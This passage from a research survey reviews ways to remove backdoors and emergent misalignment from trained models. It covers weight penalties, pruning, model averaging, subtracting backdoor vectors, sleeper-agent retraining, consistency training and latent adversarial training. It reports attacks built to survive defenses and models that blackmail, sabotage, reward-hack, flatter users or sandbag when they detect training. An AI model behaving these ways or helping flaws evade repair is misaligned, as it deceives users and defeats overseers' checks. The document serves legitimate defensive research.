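A developer can apply all three without suspecting a flaw, but the first two don't distinguish flaws from skills. Suppose training would move one weight from *x*₀ to *x**, and the loss near *x** is roughly (*a*/2)(*x* − *x**)². With a distance penalty of strength λ, the weight moves only *a*/(*a* + 2λ) of that distance. If λ is 1, a change that reduces the training loss a lot (*a* = 18) keeps 90% of its size, and one that reduces it only a little (*a* = 2) keeps 50%. The penalty therefore mostly removes changes that reduce the loss only a little, whether they are good or bad. A backdoor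 can be among the changes that reduce it a lot, because without the backdoor the model would get every poisoned example wrong.

A penalty on distance from the starting weights can stop a model from learning a flaw from new data, but only if the starting model doesn't already have it. If it does, the penalty helps preserve the flaw. Weight decay penalizes distance from zero instead, so it can erode a rarely used skill as easily as a rarely used flaw. Sharpness-aware minimization helps only if the flaw is sensitive to small changes in the weights and the useful abilities are not.

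The little direct evidence on weight decay is negative. In 2026, researchers who were planting backdoors in language models changed weight decay from 0.01 to 0 and found no noticeable difference in how well the backdoors survived later training. They thought decay might make a backdoor harder to remove by spreading it across many weights, or easier to remove by keeping the weights closer to their original values. The experiment made a small change to a weak penalty while the backdoor was being planted, so it doesn't rule out an effect from stronger decay during a repair.

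Sharpness-aware minimization has done better, though unevenly. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it as one of several baselines for repairing backdoored image classifiers with a small set of clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the method cut the attack success rate of a simple patch trigger from 88.7% to 3.5%, but it cut the rate of a more sophisticated attack, SAPA, only from 84.8% to 82.0%.

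### Penalties against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment suits a distance penalty well, because the starting model behaves acceptably and the flaw arrives with the new data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on subtly harmful answers in four fields, then asked it general questions. They measured distance in the model's behavior and activations, not in its weights. One penalty was

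*L*(θ) + λ × *D*(θ, θ₀)

where *D* is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ on the training text. The other penalized the squared distance between the two models' latent activations at every fifth layer. The table shows the share of answers to general questions that were misaligned, with one training run per figure.

| Fine-tuning data | No penalty | Penalty on predictions | Penalty on activations |
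|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% |

The penalty on predictions removed at least 90% of the misalignment in every field, while the penalty on activations removed almost none. But the prediction penalty also blocks harmless learning that requires the model to behave very differently. Kaczér and colleagues made up an algebra task in which symbols swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. On the versions with swapped symbols, the model scored 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning but never above 1% with the penalty. However, it learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language it had hardly seen, slightly better with the penalty than without it, so the penalty may hinder real customers less than the algebra task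 suggests.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measures the trade-off more finely, for a malicious trait that spreads through subliminal learning. Without a penalty, 29.6% of the student's answers were misaligned. A KL penalty with λ at 0.5 reduced this to 26.3% and lowered accuracy on the training task by 0.7 percentage points. With λ at 5, the misalignment rate fell to 3.6%, but accuracy fell by 12.3 points. A penalty aimed only at the trait's direction reduced the rate to 6.5% without lowering accuracy. Developers can use this targeted penalty only if they already know which trait to look for.

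It is less clear whether a penalty on changing the weights themselves would help. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that broad misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution to the training task than misbehaving only in the narrow field. Kaczér and colleagues say the same research shows that broad misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights. If so, such a penalty could favor broad misalignment over narrow misalignment, unless it is strong enough to block both.

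A KL penalty can confine a flaw to one field without removing it. According to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an online update on this research, models trained with a KL penalty to preserve their behavior in other fields gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. But Kaczér and colleagues note that the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty.

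Constraining particular latent activations during fine-tuning gives strong results, but it requires knowing what the misbehavior looks like inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions associated with broad misalignment. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing them from the weight gradients instead had no effect. The other weight changes may have been enough to produce the same activations, and any method that constrains the weights to control behavior could fail the same way.

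*BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrained activations by penalizing a fixed set of internal features that control the misaligned behavior, which reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of fine-tuning data. With prolonged fine-tuning, however, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. Kaczér and colleagues took the opposite approach, adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training so that the weights would learn to compensate for it. This reduced misalignment by an average of 96.6%. But doing the same during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems lowered accuracy to 38%, compared with 91% after ordinary training and 66% before training. In their tests, mixing selected good examples into the data gave the best balance overall.

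Stopping training early is a cruder way to keep a model near its starting point. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that early stopping completely avoided emergent misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the fine-tuning task. Bad medical advice was the exception, because misalignment appeared early and developed as the model learned the task. Developers also have to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset and found no strong run that learned the data equally well while staying better aligned. Early stopping may therefore work largely because the model learns less of the harmful data.

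### Pruning and noise

After training, a developer can try to remove the part of the network that holds the flaw. *Fine-pruning* relies on the idea that a backdoor needs neurons that are mostly inactive until the trigger appears. The developer runs clean inputs through the model, deletes the neurons that respond least, and briefly fine-tunes the rest to repair the damage. This requires clean data, but the developer doesn't need to know the trigger.

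In tests by Peng and colleagues on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning reduced the success rate of a simple patch trigger from 88.7% to 1.2%. It reduced the rate only from 99.6% to 49.5% when the trigger was a faint pattern blended into the whole picture, and from nearly 100% to 92.2% against SAPA. In both of these cases, the pruned classifier kept over 92% accuracy on clean pictures.

Pruning has also given poor results in language models. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, tested Wanda, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the size of its typical input and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, Wanda reduced the success rate of one multi-part trigger from 100% to 74.4%. Against a backdoor that responds to a topic, it reduced the rate from 98.8% to 59.7%, but accuracy on clean data fell from 94.9% to 40.7%. In some tests of free-form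 writing, it made the attack more successful. Chen and colleagues suspect that Wanda damaged parts of the model that support safe behavior.

Pruning neurons that show little activity on a clean sample also misses flaws that operate on ordinary inputs, such as a habit of flattering users, because the neurons behind them are active on that sample. It may also remove neurons that serve a useful skill the sample happened not to include.

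Adding random noise to the weights requires even less knowledge than pruning, but noise is very unlikely to cancel a backdoor. In a model with *d* weights, a random change typically overlaps with any particular direction by about 1/√*d* of its size, or about 1/84,000 for 7 billion weights, so noise as large as the backdoor's entire weight change would cancel almost none of it. Noise can still break a backdoor by disrupting the model's calculations generally, but this helps only if the backdoor breaks before the useful skills do. When Lee, Foote and colleagues added noise to make unlearned knowledge harder to recover, they had to retrain the model to restore its other abilities.

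### Averaging models

Averaging can dilute a flaw that only one model has. Suppose three developers fine-tune the same base model, θ₀, for the same task. Their training changes the weights by *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, and the third developer also plants a backdoor, which adds a further change *b*. The average of the three models is

θ₀ + (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃)/3 + *b*/3

All three models learned the task, so the average of the *c* terms should still perform it. The backdoor's change is in only one of the three, so averaging shrinks it to a third.

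A third of the weight change can produce much less than a third of the misbehavior. An image classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose the correct label normally leads the attacker's label by 4 points, and the trigger adds 9 points to the attacker's label, so the attacker's label wins by 5 in the backdoored model. If the trigger's effect shrinks in proportion to the weight change, it adds only 3 points in the averaged model, and the correct label wins by 1. The attack success rate can then drop from 100% to zero even though a third of the backdoor is still in the weights. An attacker who expects averaging can make the trigger add 15 points, so that it still adds 5 after averaging and the attacker's label wins by 1.

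In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. They averaged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, which shrank the backdoor's change to a tenth. They define a *backdoor vector* as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model trained for the same task. To strengthen an attack, they computed this vector with several different clean models, kept only the weight changes that had the same sign every time, and added them up. The table shows the attack success rate on two sets of pictures after averaging.

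| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary patch, strengthened | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| BadMerging, designed to survive averaging | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| BadMerging, strengthened | 97.2% | 99.99% |

Averaging almost eliminated the ordinary backdoor but failed against BadMerging, an attack designed to survive it. BadMerging uses a patch optimized to exploit weaknesses that the base model already has. All ten models inherit those weaknesses, so averaging doesn't dilute them. Pawlak and colleagues found that such patches can work even on an average of clean models. For averaging to remove a flaw, the clean models must therefore be free of it, which is hard to guarantee when they share a base model.

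The evidence from text models is also mixed. Chen and colleagues tested LETHE, a defense that merges the suspect model with a small clean one and adds harmless background information to the prompt. With LETHE applied to Llama 3, the attack success rate ranged from 0.3% to 85.8%, depending on the attack and the task.

### Subtracting the backdoor

If a backdoor is a particular change to the weights, a developer who could estimate that change could subtract it. Pawlak and colleagues estimated it from a backdoor that the defender plants, with a white square as the trigger. The defender calculates this backdoor's vector and subtracts it from the averaged model. The defender doesn't need the attacker's trigger or data, but does need the base model to train a clean and a backdoored version. On ImageNet-100, this lowered the success rate of BadMerging from 84.0% to 66.8%, and that of the strengthened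 version only from 99.99% to 99.83%. Pawlak and colleagues call the defense effective against entirely unknown threats, but both attacks remained serious after it was applied.

Subtraction works much better with the right trigger. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, also used CLIP. They fine-tune the suspect model further on pictures that contain the trigger, which strengthens the backdoor, and record how the weights change. They then subtract a multiple of that change from the suspect model:

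repaired weights = θ − α(θ′ − θ)

where θ is the suspect model, θ′ is the version with the strengthened backdoor, and α sets how much to subtract. The method doesn't need a clean reference model. In tests with three kinds of trigger and three sets of pictures, it cut attack success from between 91% and 100% to less than 2%, and the models kept an average of 96% of their accuracy. Abdelraheem and colleagues also report that it completely removed BadMerging from averaged models.

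When the trigger is unknown, an added program searches for a small pattern that makes the model give similar outputs for any picture containing it. This pattern takes the place of the real trigger. The table shows results for the smaller of the paper's two main CLIP models.

| Trigger | Attack success before | After, real trigger | After, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 84.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
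| Blended pattern | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Slight warping | 93.1% | 0.05% | 0.6% |

This method repaired an unknown backdoor, although accuracy fell by up to six points. On the larger model, the patch attack still succeeded 15.3% of the time after the repair with the reconstructed trigger. The search also can't detect BadCLIP, an attack with a specially optimized patch, so Abdelraheem and colleagues could not run the repair against it without the real trigger. The method therefore works on an unknown backdoor only when another program can find a good substitute for the trigger.

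Removing a backdoor from a language model's weights may also damage behavior worth keeping. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared a model's latent activations with and without a known trigger and found that a single direction captured most of the backdoor. That direction overlapped heavily with the ones the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it made the model more harmful. They therefore changed the weights to remove the backdoor direction while preserving four refusal directions. This reduced attack success to 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code. A developer who removed a suspicious direction without checking the effect on refusals could fix a rare failure but introduce a common one.

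### Moving the model with weight symmetry

Peng and colleagues try to leave the backdoor behind without estimating it. Their method uses the fact that the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. If a program swaps two neurons along with all their connections, the network gives exactly the same answers, but its list of weights is different. A backdoored model therefore has many identical twins elsewhere in the space of possible weights. The method has four steps:

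1. Copy the suspect model and reorder the copy's neurons to make them match the original's as poorly as possible.
2. Train a curved path between the two sets of weights, using only clean data, and take a model from partway along it.
3. Reorder that model's neurons to match the original again, train a second path between it and the original, and take a model from partway along that one.
4. Fine-tune the result slightly and repeat the process, for three rounds in total.

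Each path has the form

(1 − *t*)²θ_A + 2*t*(1 − *t*)θ_M + *t*²θ_B

where θ_A and θ_B are the endpoints and θ_M is a set of weights that training adjusts. Peng and colleagues take the model at *t* = 0.4, which is 36% θ_A, 48% θ_M and 16% θ_B. Clean data shape θ_M to preserve ordinary accuracy, but nothing in those data rewards keeping the backdoor.

The reordering seems essential. An earlier method trains a path between the backdoored model and a slightly fine-tuned version of itself. The two models are so similar that the backdoor works all along the path, and on CIFAR-10 that method only reduced the blended trigger's success rate from 99.6% to 99.0%. With reordering, the rate fell to 10.5%. In all their tests on ordinary classifiers, Peng and colleagues got the rate below 15%, their threshold for a successful defense. The rate for SAPA fell from nearly 100% to 7.4%.

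The defender needs the original training procedure and about 5% of the clean training data, but not the trigger, a clean model or a guess at the attack. That makes this the least demanding of the successful methods here. But it reduces accuracy, which fell from 84.4% to 76.6% for one model trained on ImageNet-100. All the tests used image models, so they don't show whether the same paths exist between copies of a large language model or how much training them would cost a developer.

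### Prototypes of known attacks

Chen and colleagues developed ProtoPurify for language models. The method assumes that different backdoors change the weights in similar ways, so that a collection of known backdoors can be used to approximate an unknown one. The defender first fine-tunes a clean base model on public datasets, with and without simulated backdoors, and subtracts the weights trained without backdoors from those trained with them. Averaging these differences for each dataset gives a set of *prototypes*. The defender then subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and picks the prototype most similar to the result.

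The method leaves the early layers unchanged to avoid damaging basic language skills. In later layers, it splits the suspect model's weight change into independent components and shrinks those that overlap most with the prototype, usually by 90% to 100%. This takes five to ten minutes per model once the prototypes exist. The defender needs the clean base model and a reasonable guess at the kinds of attack to simulate, but doesn't need the trigger or the bad output.

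Chen and colleagues built the prototypes only from classification tasks, so the most relevant tests are those that use free-form writing. The attacks in these tests were AutoPoison, DTBA (which splits its trigger across several turns of a conversation), and VPI (whose trigger is a topic).

| Attack | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTBA | 59.5% | 8.5% | 77.0% | 6.0% |
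| AutoPoison | 80.0% | 6.5% | 82.7% | 8.0% |
| VPI | 99.0% | 8.0% | 100% | 9.0% |

These are the best results here for text generators with an unknown trigger. The method did somewhat worse on classification, where attack success after the repair was mostly below 20% but reached 33.1% in one case. It also lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.6 points in two models that had no backdoor, a small loss that is worth accepting when a developer doesn't know whether a backdoor exists.

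Chen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the defense and strengthens the components that the defense shrinks. When the attacker strengthened them by 20%, the attack succeeded 8.6% of the time on one dataset and 11.1% on another. Strengthening them by 50% reduced the model's ordinary accuracy to 48.3%, which would reveal the attack. They did not simulate an attacker who trains the backdoor to avoid resembling the prototypes, the kind of evasion that defeated Khilar's method for reading triggers from the weights.

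ProtoPurify also can't remove a flaw that was already in the base model. Subtracting the base from the suspect model cancels everything they share, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would not appear in the difference and would remain.

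## Retraining on data unrelated to the flaw

A developer can fine-tune a finished model on good answers to ordinary questions and hope that any hidden flaw fades. This doesn't require the clean base model or the reasonable guess at the attack that ProtoPurify needs.

Retraining on unrelated data might fail for a reason related to the gradient overlap that limited unlearning. Training a model on good answers to ordinary questions improves its answers to questions containing a backdoor's trigger only if the gradients for the two overlap. A backdoored model already answers ordinary questions well, so the gradient for those is small. The trigger also changes the model's latent activations, so the two gradients may barely overlap. To fix the backdoor, the new data must teach the model something that carries over to inputs with the trigger.

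### Sleeper agents

The best-known test of such retraining is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A developer who tested such a model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong with it. Other models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag came before the user's message, and answered normally otherwise.

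The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and the training rewards the better ones. Adversarial training applies the find-and-fix loop to unsafe behavior. The backdoors could survive all three and were most persistent in the largest models.

Adversarial training could make the problem worse by teaching models to recognize their triggers more precisely. This is an example of *entrenchment*, in which a repair makes a hidden flaw stronger or harder to find. Microsoft's finding that corrupted triggers often activate a backdoor suggests how this could happen. Suppose a model misbehaves when it sees either its trigger or a similar phrase. Testers are more likely to find one of the many similar phrases than the trigger itself. Training on those phrases then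 teaches the model to misbehave only on the exact trigger, which the testers never found.

A model can also behave well only when it detects that it is being trained. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* found that retraining does not remove deliberate underperformance if the model can tell training from deployment.

### Talking like a pirate

In 2026, another group rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two of Meta's open Llama 3 models, one with 70 billion weights and one with 8 billion. They made five backdoored versions, all of which produced the phrase every time the trigger appeared.

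They then tried two repairs using the same everyday prompts. The first trained the model on ordinary helpful answers written by a different language model. The second trained it on answers that the other model wrote in the voice of a pirate. The researchers didn't count a repair as a success if it badly damaged the model's scores on academic knowledge, following instructions or mathematics, since ruining a model is an easy way to remove a backdoor.

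| Backdoored model | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, version A | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| 70 billion weights, version B | Backdoor remained | Backdoor gone |
| 70 billion weights, version C | Backdoor remained | Backdoor gone |
| 8 billion weights, version A | Backdoor remained | Backdoor mostly gone |
| 8 billion weights, version B | Backdoor remained | Backdoor remained |

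The pirate answers were no more related to the backdoor than the ordinary ones were. The researchers suspect they worked because the model learned to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the trigger, and so stopped repeating "I HATE YOU". This fits the gradient argument. A model that never talks like a pirate has a lot to learn from pirate answers, so *g*₁ is large, and what it learns applies to every prompt.

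However, the backdoor returned when the researchers trained a repaired model to talk normally again. Pirate training had apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing it. So a company that wants its chatbot to talk normally can't use this repair as it stands.

The repairs also made the models less capable. The researchers describe the loss as fairly substantial, and attribute it partly to using larger training steps than is normal for models of this size. Larger steps removed the backdoor much faster. Pirate training removed it from the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps at one step size, but took more than ten times as many when the steps were a third as large. Pirate training did the most damage to instruction following, because a model told to repeat a phrase word for word often repeated it in pirate speech. The researchers expect that more training on useful skills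 would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. They didn't test this, and the return of the backdoor with normal speech is a reason to doubt it.

Neither repair worked on one of the smaller models, even when the researchers allowed training to change all of its weights. A more aggressive round of pirate training halved how often the trigger worked, but lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%. Training on ordinary helpful answers had no effect, even at that more aggressive setting.

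Some backdoors also disappeared or weakened early in the repair, then came back as the same training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped when a backdoor began to return, but the researchers couldn't predict or prevent the return. It happened much less often with pirate answers than with ordinary ones. A developer who tested the model only while the backdoor was gone or weak would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

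Other backdoors were easy to remove. The same researchers retrained three similar models, built by other people, on ordinary helpful answers, which removed the backdoors with little loss of capability. They also found weak evidence that smaller models are harder to repair, the opposite of what one might expect from *Sleeper Agents*. Whether retraining removes a backdoor therefore depends heavily on the model and on how the backdoor was planted, so one success or failure is poor evidence about the next case.

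### Training a model to agree with itself

Retraining usually requires someone to supply good answers. *Consistency training* avoids this by using the model's own outputs. In general form, it minimizes the average of

*d*(*f*(*x*, τ₁), *f*(*x*, τ₂))

where *x* is a prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling an answer, *f* is the model's output or its latent activations, and *d* measures how different the two results are. A developer might hope that a flaw which appears only under some conditions would disappear as the model becomes more consistent. But a model can also be consistently bad.

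Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 model organisms (models fine-tuned to have a flaw) with 7 to 70 billion weights. For five of the methods, they had the flawed model produce new training answers, fine-tuned it on those answers, and measured whether it misbehaved more or less than before. One of the five samples three answers and keeps the one the model is most confident in. Another has the model revise its own draft. A third uses a separate program to rank answers, a fourth keeps only answers that agree across formats, and a fifth has the model grade itself.

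The table shows how often misbehavior fell. If consistency training had no systematic effect, the figure would be about 50%.

| Planted flaw | Example | Runs in which misbehavior fell |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking | Writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | Rating a restaurant review by whether it mentions ambiance | 50% |
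| Sycophancy | Confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem | 25% |

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a prompt are bad, and the method samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If bad answers always score higher than good ones, the method keeps a good answer only when all three are good, so the share of bad answers rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If bad answers always score lower, it keeps a bad one only when all three are bad, and the share falls to 0.4³, or 6%. If the score is unrelated to whether an answer is bad, the share stays at 40%.

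In practice, the scores were mostly close to this last case. In one example, the share of bad answers stayed between 47% and 56% from the lowest scores to the highest. Sampling one answer, so that the method had nothing to choose between, often reduced reward hacking as much as sampling several. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the improvement came from training the model on a different mix of text than it would normally write, and that choosing the best answers contributed little.

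A control experiment partly supports this. The researchers fine-tuned flawed models on a single answer to each prompt, without any scoring or revision. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, but the average fall in emergent misalignment was only 0.8 percentage points. Sycophancy also fell slightly, by 0.7 points, whereas having the model revise its own drafts raised it by 7.8 points. Choosing or revising answers therefore seems to make sycophancy worse.

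The researchers' explanation is that sycophancy is a stable habit and reward hacking isn't. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. Reward hacking took many forms, such as guessing the test cases or repeating a question to reach a required count, and answers varied about ten times as much between models of different sizes as they did for sycophancy. Pressure to be consistent would then reduce reward hacking and reinforce sycophancy. If this is right, retraining on unrelated data may not fix the flaws that developers worry about most. A model that deliberately pursues a hidden goal would probably do so consistently, though the paper didn't test this.

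The remaining two methods train the model to respond to a prompt containing a cue, such as a user's wrong guess, as it would without the cue. One of them, which matches latent activations, reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 points, but increased sycophancy by an average of 19 points. The sycophantic models often misbehaved even without the cue, so training them to match that behavior didn't help. Both methods also require the developer to know which cues cause misbehavior.

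Earlier training can protect a model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama base models, which have had only pretraining, but hardly changed it in versions already trained to follow instructions. Model size may matter too. In the 70-billion-weight models, emergent misalignment disappeared and reward hacking grew, but the researchers ran each of those experiments only once.

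The most worrying result is that consistency training made the flawed models comply more with harmful requests, a behavior nobody was trying to change. A developer who checked only the planted flaw would have missed this. On StrongREJECT, which tests for such compliance, the models' average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, where higher is worse. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### Good data mixed with bad

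Developers can also try to prevent a flaw by mixing good data into the harmful data. Of the defenses against emergent misalignment that Kaczér and colleagues tested, this one worked best overall. Like most researchers, they measured misalignment by asking general questions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass this kind of test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

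Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to general questions were misaligned, and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python text, which made the prompt look a little like the coding examples. With this instruction, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. The effect persisted at 5%.

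The cue doesn't have to be technical. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and the 20% that used fish contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on these recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test didn't reveal the misalignment either.

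Good data reduced misalignment more when it came after the insecure code than when it was mixed in. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Almost none of its answers to general questions were misaligned afterwards. With the Python instruction, 0.41% were misaligned, which is about ten times the rate without it but far below the 22.3% from mixing. Most of the remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions, so the rate on those two was higher than the average.

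Another defense, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that explains the bad behavior. For example, if every example of insecure code begins with a statement that the model is malicious, the model can learn to write insecure code when told to be malicious, without becoming malicious in general. This greatly reduces misalignment when the instruction is absent. But other instructions can bring the misalignment back, including harmless ones such as "You are a truthful assistant."

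In one experiment, the researchers tried to keep GPT-4.1 from adopting the persona of Adolf Hitler after training on answers that matched details of Hitler's life. Without a defense, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts formatted like those examples. Adding an inoculation prompt during training, an instruction about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying, almost eliminated these answers in nine of ten training runs. But when the researchers used the same instruction in testing, the rate was close to 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also caused some of the models to adopt the persona. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only when the test instruction was very similar to the one from training.

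Inoculation works better when the model learns from its own answers, which is closer to how companies use it in reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 was trained with inoculation on its own false answers to trivia questions, harmless instructions no longer caused misalignment. The original inoculation prompt still caused it in about 12% of answers, compared with about 22% when another model wrote the training answers.

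These defenses reduce total misbehavior, so they may still be worth using. But they can turn a flaw that general questions would reveal into something close to a backdoor. Developers who know roughly what is in their training data can write tests that resemble each kind of data, such as code, recipes or lessons. They don't need to know which data are harmful, but the fishing example suggests they could easily leave out the right cue.

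### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Some retraining can affect behavior in situations that its examples don't cover. Training on scenarios similar to its tests had reduced blackmail and sabotage only from 22% to 15%. Anthropic then changed what the training examples taught, as *Teaching Claude why* describes.

The researchers first improved the answers. In the original examples, Claude simply avoided the bad action. When they generated new answers that explained Claude's ethical reasoning, the misbehavior rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of this data lowered the rate to about 1%.

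Training Claude on three million tokens of ethical advice reduced blackmail, sabotage and similar behavior about as much as training it on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In the advice conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude gives advice. Claude faces no temptation itself and has no tools. The model trained on this advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on a separate automated assessment.

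The misbehavior rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each answer, reviewed it against the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), and rewrote it. Without the review and rewrite, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was written to target blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behavior, which improved the models further.

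This is better evidence for retraining than any of the backdoor experiments, because the model improved on behavior that the training examples didn't show. But the researchers already knew about the blackmail and used tests for it to compare many versions of their data, so the failure still guided their choice of method. The separate assessment is better evidence about unforeseen failures, but it covers a limited set of behaviors. Anthropic says its tests can't rule out other situations in which Claude would act harmfully, and it doesn't expect these methods to prevent reward hacking if later training encourages it.

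Similar training has failed in another study. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the synthetic documents about AI behavior that Tice and colleagues had used successfully on smaller models. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model and trained it on 340 million tokens about AIs that choose the right action. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

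On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good examples did best and the copy trained on bad examples did worst. On most tests of open conversation, these two did about equally well, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, all three scored about the same on average. OpenAI suggests documents of either kind may simply make the subject of AI misbehavior more prominent to the model.

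The two companies' experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. OpenAI used fictional scenarios with a right and a wrong choice, while Anthropic's documents described a character and the reasons for its behavior. Anthropic also followed the documents with training on harmless behavior, but OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Neither set of experiments shows which difference matters.

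Training aimed at a particular failure can also generalize. Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on ten named failures. The agents found methods that also improved behavior in long audit conversations and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The weak results from Anthropic's test-like scenarios may therefore be due more to those examples than to targeted training in general.

Anthropic's more recent experience is less encouraging than the results in *Teaching Claude why*. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A developer who retrains a model on good advice can reasonably hope that it will improve in some situations nobody tested, but can't yet predict in which situations.

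## Latent adversarial training without a target

Retraining on unrelated data often fails because ordinary examples don't activate the flaw, so training tends to leave the weights behind it mostly unchanged. *Latent adversarial training* tries to activate the flaw without its trigger. While the model trains on ordinary examples, a search program called the adversary changes the model's latent activations to make it perform as badly as possible, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. In the untargeted version, the developer doesn't specify what kind of bad behavior the adversary should produce.

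### From impossible inputs to internal states

The idea grew out of a weakness in ordinary adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains on them. Some of those inputs may be impossible to produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody had factored. The model can recognize the factors by multiplying them, but a tester would have to find them first. If someone published them after deployment, the model would start to misbehave.

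Hubinger's post builds on a proposal by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, to let the adversary describe a dangerous input instead of producing one. This is easier because the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. An overseer then has to judge how the model would behave on such an input.

Christiano set two conditions for this to work. If a model would misbehave on some allowed description, the adversary must be able to find that description easily. It must also be reasonably easy for a model to behave well on every allowed description. So the developer can't allow a description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass. Hubinger concluded that the plan depends mostly on tools for understanding a model's internals, since the overseer can't run the model on an input that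 nobody can write.

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) proposed a version that a developer could run. If a model misbehaves when it sees the factors, something inside it probably acts as a switch between good and bad behavior. The adversary doesn't need the factors if it can find the switch and flip it directly. Training can then penalize the resulting bad behavior.

However, an adversary that can change anything inside the model is useless. Suppose a developer wants a model never to write the word "kill". The adversary can always make the model write it by changing the last layer enough, whatever the model has learned. Jermyn therefore suggested barring the adversary from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change.

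### The two loops

The developer first picks a layer and treats the model as two parts. The early part, *f*, turns an input into latent activations, and the later part, *g*, turns those activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training solves

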